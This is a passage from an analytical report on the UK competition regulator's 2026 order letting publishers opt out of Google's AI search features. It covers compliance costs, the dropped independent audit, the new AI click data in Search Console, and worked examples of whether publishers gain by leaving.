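| Data transfer for websites and others | At least £25 million to £50 million | CMA |
| Electricity for Google's extra crawling | £30 million to £45 million | CMA |

Google's figure for its direct costs covers building and running a second crawler and a second index. Google said it would also have to retrain its models on only what the new crawler had collected. It described its figures as "directional only" because such costs are hard to forecast.

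The CMA's estimate for data transfer is easier to check. It is based on websites sending Google an extra 30 million gigabytes a month, or 30% of the size of Google's index, at 12 cents a gigabyte, which comes to about $43 million a year. The CMA converted this to pounds, assumed no cost in the first year and averaged the discounted total over five years to get around £25 million a year. The higher figure is based on twice as much data.

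Both figures could be too high. The price is Google's cloud rate for small volumes sent between continents, and large sites probably pay less. Cloudflare had stressed that sites would save money by blocking the AI crawlers, but the calculation leaves this out. The cost to any one site would also be small. Google's crawlers account for about 4% of web traffic, according to Cloudflare data that the CMA cites, so 30% more crawling would add roughly 1% to traffic. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said they would hardly notice. The CMA answered that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index.

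Publishers also pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that these are far smaller. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, and Google's other crawlers together made less than 8%. The Association of Online Publishers cited Microsoft and OpenAI as companies with separate crawlers, but Microsoft told the CMA that requiring separation would be disproportionate.

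Google could afford £150 million for separation, which is 0.7% of the £21.5 billion or so that Press Gazette estimates it took in UK advertising spending in 2025. But the CMA had to compare separation with the controls. It published no total cost for the controls, so outsiders can't calculate the difference. Still, Google had conceded that the controls would cost less, and it was testing the toggle by June. Crawling much of the web a second time would almost certainly cost more than adding a setting to the existing system. Publishers who want separation would do better to show that the controls fail in practice than to dispute the CMA's cost comparison.

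### Cowen's timetable

Tim Cowen (spelled Cowan in Press Gazette), co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, welcomed the order in principle but called the decision "not fit for purpose", largely because of its pace. He said that the obligations would take effect in six months and that Google would "then have nine months to implement". Together, these periods total 15 months, ending in September 2027.

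In fact both periods run from 3 June 2026, so the last of the duties applies from March 2027. Cowen seems to have been unsure, because later in the same statement he said the harm would continue for "another nine months".

Even that was too pessimistic about the toggle, which websites everywhere had by the end of August. Its early arrival supports what the Financial Times and others had told the CMA, that Google needed less than six months. It also means the long deadline harmed publishers less than Cowen feared.

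The delay still disadvantaged publishers. The clause against retaliation came into force only in December, so a publisher that opted out in September had Google's assurance that its ranking would not suffer, but could not yet rely on the order if it did. Publishers also had no right to click figures during those months, when they might have wanted them to help decide whether to opt out.

Cowen predicted that nobody would know whether Google was complying until late 2027. Google's first compliance report covers the six months before the duties applied, so it can give little evidence of whether the controls work under the order. The second, due in July 2027, should be the first to cover a period when most of the order was in force, though it will presumably include only about three months of page-level control. Cowen's date was therefore a few months too late, but publishers will still wait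 more than a year for a useful report, as Cowen expected.

He gave no evidence for his warning that most independent publishers "could be gone" within a year. Small publishers have lost a much larger share of their search traffic than big ones, so the worry is reasonable, but we can't tell from a fall in traffic how many will close.

### Monitoring and the missing audit

Cowen compared Google's six-monthly reports with the quarterly ones the CMA required in an earlier case about Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to replace advertising cookies in its Chrome browser. In the consultation, his group had asked for daily data. It suggested that Google create a public website, similar to Google Trends, showing the number of clicks it sends to other sites.

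Such a site would be useful for tracking traffic but a poor test of compliance. Clicks would barely change if Google respected every opt-out but few publishers opted out, and they would rise during a big news story even if Google ignored the opt-outs.

An independent audit would have been a better test. In January the CMA proposed that an outside expert check Google's controls at the start and that Google publish the result. The audit would have included adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make opted-out content appear. For example, an auditor could put an invented fact on an excluded page, wait for Google to crawl it and then ask AI Mode about it. Publishers can try this too, but they cannot inspect Google's training data, as an auditor with access to Google's systems might.

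The CMA wanted an independent audit because publishers did not trust Google to run its controls as it said it did. DMG Media, the Financial Times and the News Media Association were among the audit's supporters. Google objected that a third-party audit would be inefficient and disproportionate, and proposed relying on its internal processes instead.

In June the CMA dropped the audit requirement. Instead, it required Google to submit an implementation plan within a month, setting out its internal policies, how it would monitor them and who would oversee them. The CMA considered that this plan and the later reports made the audit unnecessary, and it also wanted to limit the burden on Google.

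This is the weakest part of the CMA's reasoning. The CMA gave no sign in its decision that publishers had come to trust Google since January, and a plan written by Google lacks the independence the CMA had valued. The saving was also modest, since the CMA itself thought compliance costs were likely to be small compared with the benefits of the order.

The January plan would also have required Google to report any case where a contract affected a publisher's use of the controls. The June decision does not list this among the things Google must report. Such reports would have been a direct way to check the conditions Google reportedly attached to its news pilot.

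Rosa Curling, co-executive director of Foxglove, said that the measures would let Google "mark its own homework". Foxglove's *UK regulator says Google must give journalists opt-out from AI theft* also criticises the nine-month deadline and the refusal to separate the crawlers. Curling's description fits the reports, which Google writes, but the CMA reviews them, can demand further information and can still commission an expert if it has concerns. Publishers are no longer assured of a check at the start and now depend on the CMA noticing a problem first. The CMA has since told Parliament that it will monitor Google closely through regular reporting and contact with businesses.

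### An example for other countries

Foxglove had the same worries as the Movement for an Open Web but was much happier with the result. Martha Dark, its other co-executive director, called the order "a momentous step forward" in *The UK Just Said No to Google's AI News Grab* (2026) and wrote that it should give the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority the confidence to reach the same conclusion quickly. Both were already investigating Google's use of news in its AI products after complaints by Foxglove and its partners.

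The two groups wanted different things from the CMA, which helps explain why they judged the same order so differently. Foxglove is campaigning in several countries, so a first binding rule is valuable to it even if the details are poor. It was also considering legal action in Germany, according to *Publishers Won the Right to Say No to Google's AI*, an interview with Dark by Open Society Foundations, which funds Foxglove. The Movement for an Open Web had asked the CMA to make Google show ordinary links above AI Overviews, but an opt-out doesn't change where the overview appears.

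Other regulators may find the order hard to copy. The CMA did not need to find that Google had broken the law, but the European Commission is running an antitrust investigation and has to establish an infringement first. Antitrust cases usually take longer, though they can deal with past conduct, which Kint and Cowen both wanted someone to address.

Publishers in those countries already have the toggle, so a regulator that ordered only an opt-out would mainly make the toggle permanent. To give publishers more, it would need to require something Google has not offered voluntarily, such as an independent audit or an opt-in.

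## SEO specialists on the missing click data

SEO specialists reacted less to the order than to the Search Console reports Google launched alongside the toggle. The reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but did not count clicks, and much of the specialists' first response was to complain about that.

### What the June reports contained

Google published one report for Search and another for Discover. Both showed impressions by page, country and date, and the Search report also showed them by device. The Search report combined figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Neither report included clicks or search queries, though Google said it might add more metrics over time.

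In 2025 Search Engine Land, a trade news site, explained that Google counted clicks from AI Mode and AI Overviews but included them in a site's overall Search Console totals, where owners could not filter them out. A newspaper might know that Google had sent it 50,000 visitors in a month without knowing whether 500 or 15,000 of them came from AI features. Search Engine Journal pointed out that a site's own analytics could show that a visit came from Google, but not whether it came from an AI feature.

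### "NOT Awesome"

Matt Southern collected several early responses in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. Glenn Gabe, president of G-Squared Interactive, was delighted to get AI reporting at all, but added: "No click data. NOT Awesome." The consultant Aleyda Solís noted that the reports also lacked information on prompts or topics, but called them "a start". Joy Hawkins, who owns the agency Sterling Sky, was more suspicious: "I can only imagine why they wouldn't include clicks."

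Hawkins seems to have meant that the numbers would embarrass Google. That is possible, since Google clearly had the numbers, but it was still testing the reports on a limited group of sites and may not have finished them.

Natalie Arney, a freelance consultant, wrote that the toggle gave publishers a way out and that the report "shows what it would cost to walk through it". The report should serve that purpose, but in June it could not show how many visits a publisher would lose by opting out, because it counted impressions and not clicks.

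Southern's analysis focused on this gap. Of the figures that the CMA's interpretative notes call for, Google's reports included only impressions. They lacked clicks, click-through rates and any way to identify visits from AI features. Southern warned that a publisher that opted out immediately might give up traffic it could not yet measure. He also thought this complaint might end differently from earlier ones, because Google had previously added links to its AI answers without releasing click figures but now faced a legal deadline in December.

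### Why impressions cannot settle the choice

Suppose three sites each get 100,000 impressions a month in Google's AI features. The other figures, also invented, show what each site would lose and gain by opting out.

| Site | AI impressions | Clicks lost from AI features | Clicks gained from ordinary results | Net effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
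| Product tests | 100,000 | 500 | 1,500 | +1,000 |
| Local history | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | −300 |

In June all three owners would have seen the same number, although only the product-testing site should leave. Click data would have shown that the recipe site had more to lose than the others. It would not have distinguished the product-testing site from the local history site, because both get the same number of clicks from AI features even though they should make opposite choices.

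They differ in how many people would click an ordinary result if the site were missing from the AI answer. Google's reports can't record that number because the site hasn't been left out. A site owner could estimate it with the same kind of trial exclusion that would test the effect on Top Stories.

Impressions can also make a site look healthier than it is. In *Google's 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers*, Taylor (2026) objected that Search Console records every link in an AI Overview as position one, which distorts a site's average position. If a page ranks eighth in 100 searches and appears in an AI Overview in another 100, its average position is 4.5. A marketing manager could present that as a big improvement in ranking while visits were falling.

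### "Imperfect data"

Nick LeRoy, an independent consultant, thought the complaints were overdone. He wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature* that SEO "has always operated with imperfect data". SEO specialists have long worked with estimated search volumes and incomplete records of what led to a sale, and LeRoy said some of his best results came from acting on rough signals. He accepted that the reports had gaps and wanted better data, but objected to treating each new report as either perfect or useless.

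That is sensible advice for most SEO work, where the decision is often which page to improve next and a wrong guess does little harm. Site owners need better evidence before using the toggle because it can affect a whole site at once, although they can switch back if they regret it.

LeRoy also cares less about clicks than a newspaper would. He wants to measure how often people come across a brand, because someone may first see it in an AI Overview and buy from it months later by another route. An impression without a click may therefore be worth something to a hotel chain. The missing click data mattered more to news sites that rely on advertising, because they earn nothing from readers who don't visit.

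Others were more concerned about the missing queries. In *A small insight into Ai search performance*, Rand (2026) welcomed the report but imagined learning that a page had appeared 500 times in AI answers without knowing what people had asked. Rand doubted that Google could do much about it, because people ask AI systems long and highly individual questions that would hardly fit a conventional list of keywords.

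### A label on each visit

The CMA also had to decide how publishers could check Google's claim that visits from its AI features are of higher quality. The European Publishers Council, Trainline and the News Media Association wanted Google to publish detailed indicators of quality, such as how deeply visitors engage with a site or how many go on to buy something. The CMA instead chose labelled referrals, which mark each visit as coming from an AI feature or from the rest of Search. Each site then tracks the visitor with its own analytics.

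A newspaper might find that 1,000 visits from AI features bring four new subscribers, while 1,000 visits from ordinary search results bring six. An AI visit would then be worth about two thirds as much to that newspaper as an ordinary one. A shop could make the same comparison using orders, and a free site could use pages read.

The CMA expected publishers to trust their own calculations more than a score produced by Google. It also considered a label less burdensome than a new metric, and saw a risk in making Google reveal its internal quality indicators, though it redacted what the risk was. Google had again objected that its competitors would not have to disclose as much. A label largely avoids such disclosure, since it only shows the publisher where the visitor came from.

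This was probably the better choice. Google has a stake in the claim about quality, so its own score would have settled little. But the label leaves more of the work to publishers, which will be harder for small sites with no analytics staff. It also doesn't show whether a person or a machine followed the link, which the European Publishers Council and the News Media Association had asked for. The distinction could matter more as AI agents begin to visit pages on people's behalf.

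### One figure for every AI feature

In the consultation, the most common request about metrics was for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The BBC, the Financial Times and the travel site Skyscanner were among those who asked. Several respondents said that people use the two features differently, or that the features send visitors to other sites at different rates, so separate figures would help publishers plan what to write and what to sell.

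Google told the CMA that separate figures would be "highly volatile" and difficult to compare over time. The CMA redacted the cause of the volatility, so outsiders cannot properly assess the argument. One plausible cause is that Google keeps changing which searches lead to which feature. A site's AI Overview clicks could then fall and its AI Mode clicks rise with no change in the total.

A combined click-through rate can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a site gets 80,000 impressions in AI Overviews, where 2% lead to a click, and 20,000 in AI Mode, where 0.5% do. Its combined rate is 1.7%. If Google then shifts the mix to 50,000 impressions in each, the combined rate drops to 1.25%, even though the rate in each feature hasn't changed. The site's owner would see the decline but couldn't find the cause. Google could have provided both the combined and separate figures and let publishers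 ignore any they found too noisy.

The CMA kept to combined click figures because it thought they were enough for publishers to use the controls. This is consistent with having a single toggle for both features. But the CMA had rejected separate toggles partly for lack of evidence that publishers needed them, and separate click figures would have been an obvious place to look for that evidence.

It also left out data that respondents wanted, including how often Google crawls a site and for what purpose, and which kinds of query bring up the site's pages in AI answers.

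### The clicks arrive in December

Barry Schwartz, who founded Search Engine Roundtable, wrote on 29 November that an anonymous source expected click data within weeks (*Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, 2026). He guessed that Google would start with a few users under a confidentiality agreement. Google began the rollout to sites worldwide on 1 December. The order required the data only for AI answers shown in the UK, from 3 December.

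Site owners can now see clicks and click-through rates from AI features alongside impressions, according to Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026). Google defines the rate as clicks divided by impressions, whereas the CMA's notes describe it as the percentage of users who click. If one person sees a link three times and clicks once, the rate is 33% by Google's definition and 100% by the CMA's. Google's definition is more useful here because it matches how Search Console measures ordinary results.

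Google also announced an impression share figure and query groups, neither of which the CMA had asked for. Query groups sort searches into topics, which partly answers Solís and Rand. Google said it could not show individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that both additions had yet to be released when the click data appeared.

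It is less clear whether Google had begun to label individual visits by 3 December. The new click totals can't replace those labels, because a newspaper can't match a total in Search Console with a reader who later subscribes. The label appears only in the CMA's notes, so Google may comply in some other way.

### Google's 50% and the first checks

When Google announced the data, it said that half of the sites that get impressions in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Schwartz wrote that he chuckles when he reads such statements.

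The claim is modest, because it means the other half of sites have the same or a lower click-through rate in AI features. The rate for search overall is also easy to beat, because it counts every ordinary result that someone scrolled past far down the page, and few people click on those. More importantly, the claim doesn't show whether sites lost traffic. A site could have a click-through rate of 4% in AI features and 2% overall, and still get fewer visits than it would if AI Overviews did not exist.

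Google repeated that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week. When Google's Nick Fox gave that figure in July, Southern (2026) objected in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody could check it. Site owners can now check how many of those clicks their own sites receive, but they still cannot check the total.

Specialists started comparing click-through rates the same day, and their results differed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) checked ten sites and found a much lower rate in AI features than in web search. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) found the opposite on most of the sites run by one agency's small-business clients. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) described similarly mixed figures shared online and attributed the variation to the query,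 the content and whether the AI answer gives people a reason to click. That would explain much of the difference, since someone looking for a roofer still has to contact one, while someone who wants to know why a minister resigned may be satisfied with the summary. None of these samples is large or random enough to test Google's 50% figure.

The most detailed early check of publishers' sites came from Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter on publishing strategy. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports that the click-through rate in AI features was usually lower than the site's overall rate. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site while the click-through rate fell on most. This does not necessarily mean fewer clicks, because if impressions double and the rate falls by a quarter, clicks still rise by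 half. But the findings support Taylor's warning about treating impressions as a sign of success.

The gap was widest in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of most sites' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests that people may learn enough from the AI feature that they don't click, or that Google may be using AI features for stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. The report can't show which is right.

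He also found that Google does not explain in its help pages whether the AI report counts clicks on a Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview. If it does, some of the better rates may come from Top Stories, an ordinary news feature, and a publisher could mistake them for success in AI answers. Google also has not added the AI figures to the Search Console API, through which other software collects the data, so a publisher with thousands of articles has to work inside Search Console or export the reports by hand.

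Wilson-Beales suggests that before deciding on the toggle, publishers add up their clicks from AI features, which he calls the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out. The total is an upper limit on the visits they would directly lose by leaving those features, because some of these readers would still arrive through ordinary results, and some people who now stop at the AI answer might visit the site again. He would give the decision-maker this figure for each section.

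## Whether any publisher would opt out

Wilson-Beales suggests counting the clicks "exposed" by an opt-out, which gives a publisher a rough idea of what it could lose by leaving Google's AI features. Any gain depends on whether Google can write the same summary from other sites. If it does, most people will still stop reading at the summary, and the publisher will have given up its links for nothing. Several critics of the order concluded that hardly any publishers would use the opt-out.

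### If Google can use another site

On the day of the order, Stuart Forrest, until recently global audience development director at the magazine publisher Bauer, predicted that "almost no-one" would use the control. In a LinkedIn post that Ponsford quotes, he argued that each publisher would feel commercial pressure to stay in while most of its competitors did. By the following week, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, he was also worried that Google could point to low take-up as proof that publishers were happy with AI search, even if they had stayed in only out of fear.

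The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* lists Reddit, Wikipedia, forums and pages written to rank well in search as sources Google could use in place of publishers that opt out. Many of these repeat or cite publishers' work, so a newspaper's facts could still reach an AI Overview through them. The Decoder expected the answers to get slightly worse, but not by enough to change how most people search. That is probably right for a question about tax allowances, but less likely to be right for one about a court case that only one local reporter attended.

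Nick LeRoy used the same reasoning in Search Engine Land to advise companies to stay in. If the travel company Expedia opted out, he wrote, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. Rahul Jain, chief executive of Noble, had argued before the order that opting out would "hurt most publishers more than it helps", because it removes a site from where people are looking. Search Engine Journal points out that Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so Jain had a commercial reason to argue against opting out.

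Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, told Digiday that the opt-out was "nonsensical" and that he doubted anyone would use it. He wanted publishers to be able to stop Google from training on their pages and from drawing on them when it writes answers. Publishers can already use Google-Extended to keep their pages out of training for future models, and the toggle keeps them out of answers within Search, so Bannister underrated the controls. He could still be right to doubt that publishers would use the opt-out, since they may not find it worthwhile even if it works.

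### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 searches on a subject and Google shows a summary every time. They click on ordinary results 80 times and on links in the summary 10 times. Without the summary, they would have clicked on ordinary results 150 times. These figures are invented but close to what Pew found. Suppose also that one site gets 20% of the ordinary clicks and 30% of the clicks on the summary's links.

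| What happens | Visits from ordinary results | Visits from the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays in | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| The site leaves alone | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| So many sites leave that the summary disappears | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The websites together lose 60 clicks to the summary, but a site that opts out on its own loses another three. This is a collective-action problem, because publishers would gain if enough of them opted out, even though each one loses by going first.

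Opting out gets harder as other publishers leave. Suppose the sites that had been getting half of the clicks on the summary's links withdrew, and people still clicked on the summary's links 10 times. The site in the example would then get six of those clicks instead of three, and 22 visits in total. If enough sites left, Google could no longer write the summary, and a site that had stayed until then would also get 30 visits, so every publisher would rather the others left. Publishers could try to leave together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Reddit and Wikipedia would have little reason to join.

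The example relies on several assumptions:

- Leaving does not affect the site's ordinary ranking, as Google promises.
- The summary satisfies just as many people without the site's content.
- None of the three people who would have clicked on the site in the summary clicks on its ordinary result instead.
- Every visit is worth the same, and nobody pays the site to stay or to leave.
- If the summary disappears, all the lost clicks return and the site still gets 20% of them.

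The last assumption is the least certain. Hiding AI Overviews brought back clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but publishers have never withdrawn in large enough numbers to make Google stop showing an overview. If they did, Google might well show a shorter or vaguer summary before dropping it entirely, which would bring back only some of the clicks.

In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen make a similar argument from their own data. Links inside AI Overviews brought about 8% of all clicks, so they think a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic when an overview appears, whether the publisher opts in or out. But if the links bring so few visits, a publisher also loses little by opting out, and a fairly small benefit could make it worthwhile.

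### When leaving would pay

The site in the example needs to make up only three visits, which it could do if its content were hard to replace. Suppose Google could not write a summary without the site for 300 of the 1,000 searches. The site would then get about 20 visits by leaving, one more than by staying. It would break even at about 215 such searches.

Suppose Google still showed a summary every time. The site would still break even if three more people clicked on its ordinary result because the summary no longer told them enough. Search Engine World's *Google Webmaster?* advises owners to decide by type of page, and lists original data, expert opinion and reviews among the things that are harder for AI systems to replace. Laboratory tests of appliances protect a magazine better than a news exclusive, which other sites can rewrite, because a competitor would have to buy the appliances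 and repeat the tests.

Subscriptions can also reverse the result. By opting out, the site loses 300 visits per 100,000 searches. If one visit in 500 leads to a subscription, it loses less than one subscription. It would gain overall if one existing subscriber renewed because Google no longer gave the articles away. A site that relies on advertising can't make up the lost visits this way, so Digiday expected subscription-heavy and niche publishers to be the most tempted to experiment.

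Licensing income could also affect the decision. If each visit earns 2p in advertising, a site that appears in 10 million such searches a year would lose 30,000 visits, worth £600, by opting out. Another AI company might pay more than £600 extra for articles whose content Google does not already give away in its summaries. But Google can outbid that company by paying publishers to stay, so the reported conditions on its pilot deals matter.

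### Cohen and Davies on the wrong harm

Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, who also responded to the CMA's consultation, make the fullest case against an opt-out in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026). They were writing in April about the CMA's draft, but the final order kept the feature they object to. Davies discloses that he worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022, though the article hardly favours Google, since it proposes, among other things, making the company withdraw AI Overviews.

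Cohen and Davies start by arguing that regulators have overlooked the greater harm, which is that Google now competes with publishers for readers. The CMA and the European Commission have mostly treated publishers as Google's suppliers, who have to hand over their content on poor terms because they depend on Google. Google used to send people on to the sites they chose from its results, but it now keeps many of them by putting its own answer at the top of the page.

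They compare this with the *Google Shopping* case, in which the European Commission and the EU courts ruled against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They accept that the comparison isn't exact, because Google does not rank an AI Overview among the results. But they think the broader principle still applies, which is that a dominant company must not use its position to distort competition.

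On this view, the opt-out is "a solution to the wrong problem". A competition remedy should end the harm that justified it, but an opt-out changes only whose pages Google uses. The overview still appears, and readers still stay on Google instead of visiting publishers' sites.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports this, because the clicks came back when the whole overview disappeared. The legal part of the argument applies less well to the CMA's order, which was not based on an infringement. Cohen and Davies make a good case that the order won't bring back lost readers, but the CMA designed it mainly to give publishers control and information.

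For their second argument, Cohen and Davies borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that extra options make people freer only if some of those options are worth having. Publishers used to have two options, both bad. They could supply Google's AI or leave Search. The opt-out adds a third, which Cohen and Davies consider "commercial self-sabotage" because the publisher gets no payment and its competitors keep their links.

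Cohen and Davies support this with figures from Seer Interactive, which show that sites cited in an AI Overview had almost three times the click-through rate on ordinary results as sites that weren't cited. This is weak evidence of what a site would lose by opting out, because Google may tend to cite well-known sites that answer the question well, and people would click on those more often anyway. They also confuse Google-Extended with blocking Googlebot, though the old choice was as bad as they say.

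### Publisher A

Cohen and Davies also warn that an opt-out could itself do damage. In their main example, Publisher A is a subscription news site that has opted out. It spends years investigating an elected official and finds evidence of wrongdoing. Other sites rewrite the story without doing their own reporting, and Google cites them in its AI Overview because it can't cite A.

Sites that copied Publisher A's work then get the credit and the visits that come with it. Readers get a second-hand account that may be less accurate. Google still benefits from an investigation it did not pay for, though less directly than if A had stayed in. A therefore has less reason to fund the next investigation.

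The example shows why good attribution rules can't solve the problem, since Google could accurately credit every page it used and still leave out the site that found the story. In a shorter version of the argument, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, Davies adds that the same could happen when one publisher opts out but a site that republishes its articles does not.

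The other two risks Cohen and Davies describe are political. If publishers on one side of politics opted out more often, AI Overviews could lean towards the other side. Governments and wealthy owners who want influence more than revenue would have a strong reason to stay in. Cohen and Davies also fear for democracy more generally, because readers lose the chance to choose whose account of an event they read, and small sites that offer free education or discussion may not survive.

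These warnings are hard to reconcile with the prediction that publishers won't leave. AI Overviews will not get noticeably worse or more biased if almost nobody opts out. If enough publishers leave to make them worse, Google will have a reason to pay some of them to return, a benefit Cohen and Davies say the opt-out lacks. The warnings and the prediction can both be right for specialist subjects, where two or three sites may have most of the good information, and for single stories like A's.

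Cohen and Davies discuss three alternatives:

- **An opt-in with safeguards.** They do not endorse this, but prefer it to the CMA's draft.
- **An order to withdraw AI Overviews.** This would be simple to supervise, but a regulator would have to prove that nothing milder could work.
- **A licence fee.** They consider this fair but insufficient. It would probably be lower than the revenue publishers have lost, would not bring back readers, and could leave publishers dependent on Google for money.

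The Decoder also wanted either a duty to pay, with real penalties, or a ruling that separated AI answers from ordinary search. In the worked example, the site reaches 30 visits only if the summary is removed. If removal were ordered, publishers would not have to act together, but users would lose a feature that many of them may find useful. Agarwal and Sen, whose participants rated Google about the same with or without AI Overviews, suggest the milder step of making source links much more prominent.

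### The case for trying it

Eugene Huang gave publishers the opposite advice at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London on 30 June, telling them it would be a "travesty" if none of them opted out, Tobitt reports. Huang is a co-founder and senior strategy adviser of Prorata, which sponsored the panel. He worked at Google in 2022 and 2023.

Huang accepted that the order fell short of what publishers wanted, but he gave two reasons for using the control anyway. The CMA would be watching how publishers responded, and publishers still had enough traffic to risk some of it on an experiment. If they waited 18 months or three years, their traffic might have fallen too far for them to dare.

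His company stands to gain if publishers take the advice. Prorata promises them a share of revenue in proportion to how much of their content goes into each AI answer, and that offer looks better to a publisher that has left Google's AI features. The Daily Mail was an early investor in Prorata. Another of the four panellists, Owen Meredith, had become the newspaper's managing director of public policy after leaving the News Media Association in May.

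Meredith agreed that publishers "should be looking to exercise" the right. He linked it to the CMA's fair-ranking rule, which he said should put a publisher's page above the AI Overview when that page is the most relevant result. If he were right, the case for opting out would be much stronger, because overviews lower down the page made no difference to clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. But the wording Tobitt quotes requires objective and non-discriminatory ranking, and does not specify where an AI Overview must appear.

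Josh Muncke, who leads work on generative AI at The Economist, was more neutral. He called the control "another pathway for us to test and experiment" and expected publishers to split into two groups. Some would lock down their content and draw readers to their own sites and apps, while others would make it easy for AI systems to find. The toggle suits the first group. The fourth panellist, former culture minister Ed Vaizey, compared AI companies' use of content with music piracy on Napster and said they should credit and pay for what they use. Tobitt does not report him taking a side on the toggle.

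Huang's advice is compatible with Forrest's prediction. A publisher might lose by opting out for good but still learn something useful by excluding one section for a month and then restoring it. But the experiment would show only what happens when that publisher leaves alone. In the worked example, the publisher would see visits drop from 19 to 16 and would probably opt back in. It would not see the 30 visits that publishers might get by opting out together, so publishers could each run a careful test and all decide to stay.

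### One site's 28 days outside

*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* describes the most detailed public test, in which Shepard (2026), an SEO specialist, excluded their own website from Google's AI features for 28 days. The site vanished from those features within an hour, and its impressions returned almost as quickly once the exclusion ended. Shepard shows one search from before and after the opt-out, in which the site kept first place in the ordinary results while Google still answered with links to other sites, as LeRoy had predicted.

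Google did not yet publish AI clicks, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it appeared in AI features and when it did not. He concluded that AI features had supplied about 21% of its clicks from search, although they made up only 10% of its impressions. He also found that the click-through rate on ordinary results was about 2.3% higher while the site appeared in AI features, perhaps because people trust a site more when they see it twice. Counting both effects, he put the contribution of AI search at 23%.

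These percentages are based on small numbers. The site had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day and an estimated click-through rate of 0.9%, or about five to nine clicks a day. Ordinary results gained less than one click a day. With no similar site for comparison, an effect that small could easily be due to chance. It is also far smaller than the threefold gap Cohen and Davies cite, which suggests that most of that gap has some other cause.

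Shepard warns against applying his figures to other sites, and says he had worked to get this site cited in AI answers. Its click-through rate in AI features was about twice its overall rate. In Southern's check of ten sites, the combined rate in AI features was less than half the web rate. If a site also had 10% of its impressions in AI features, but got only half the click-through rate there that it got elsewhere, those features would supply about 5% of its clicks. Many publishers may therefore lose much less of their traffic by leaving than Shepard did.

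### Who had left by December

Nobody outside Google appears to know how many sites have used the toggle. By early December 2026, neither Google nor the CMA had published a count, and no large publisher seems to have announced that it had opted out.

The available reports suggest that few publishers had opted out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, draws on Digiday's reporting from the autumn. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews. He said publishers did not want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". She was more cautious than her colleague Meredith had been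 in June. Muncke's team at The Economist had not yet tested the opt-out either.

Dicker had expected the click data just before Black Friday, when an experiment would be riskiest for publishers that earn money from shopping links. It came four days after Black Friday, and publishers outside the UK received it too, as Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) notes. It is too early to say whether the data will change anyone's mind. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday in June that with enough data "we could make that decision very quickly", so Reuters may be among the first to show whether the lack of click data was the real obstacle.

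Another explanation came from David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of news publishers that is developing standards for how AI companies report their use of content. He thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough visits that they stay in without asking for anything else. The worked example shows how few extra clicks this could take. If Google made its links more prominent and people clicked on them 20 times instead of 10, the site would lose six visits by leaving instead of three. Websites as a whole would still get 50 fewer clicks than without the summary.

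Publishers seem more willing to refuse Google when they have less traffic to lose. Digiday reported in June that some large publishers were already blocking Google-Extended, and blocking it does not affect a site's place in Search. If the same publishers do not use the toggle, it is more likely because they fear losing traffic than because they are satisfied with AI Overviews.

Google's first compliance report, due in January, must include take-up figures, but publishers will have made nearly all the decisions it covers before they could see their clicks.
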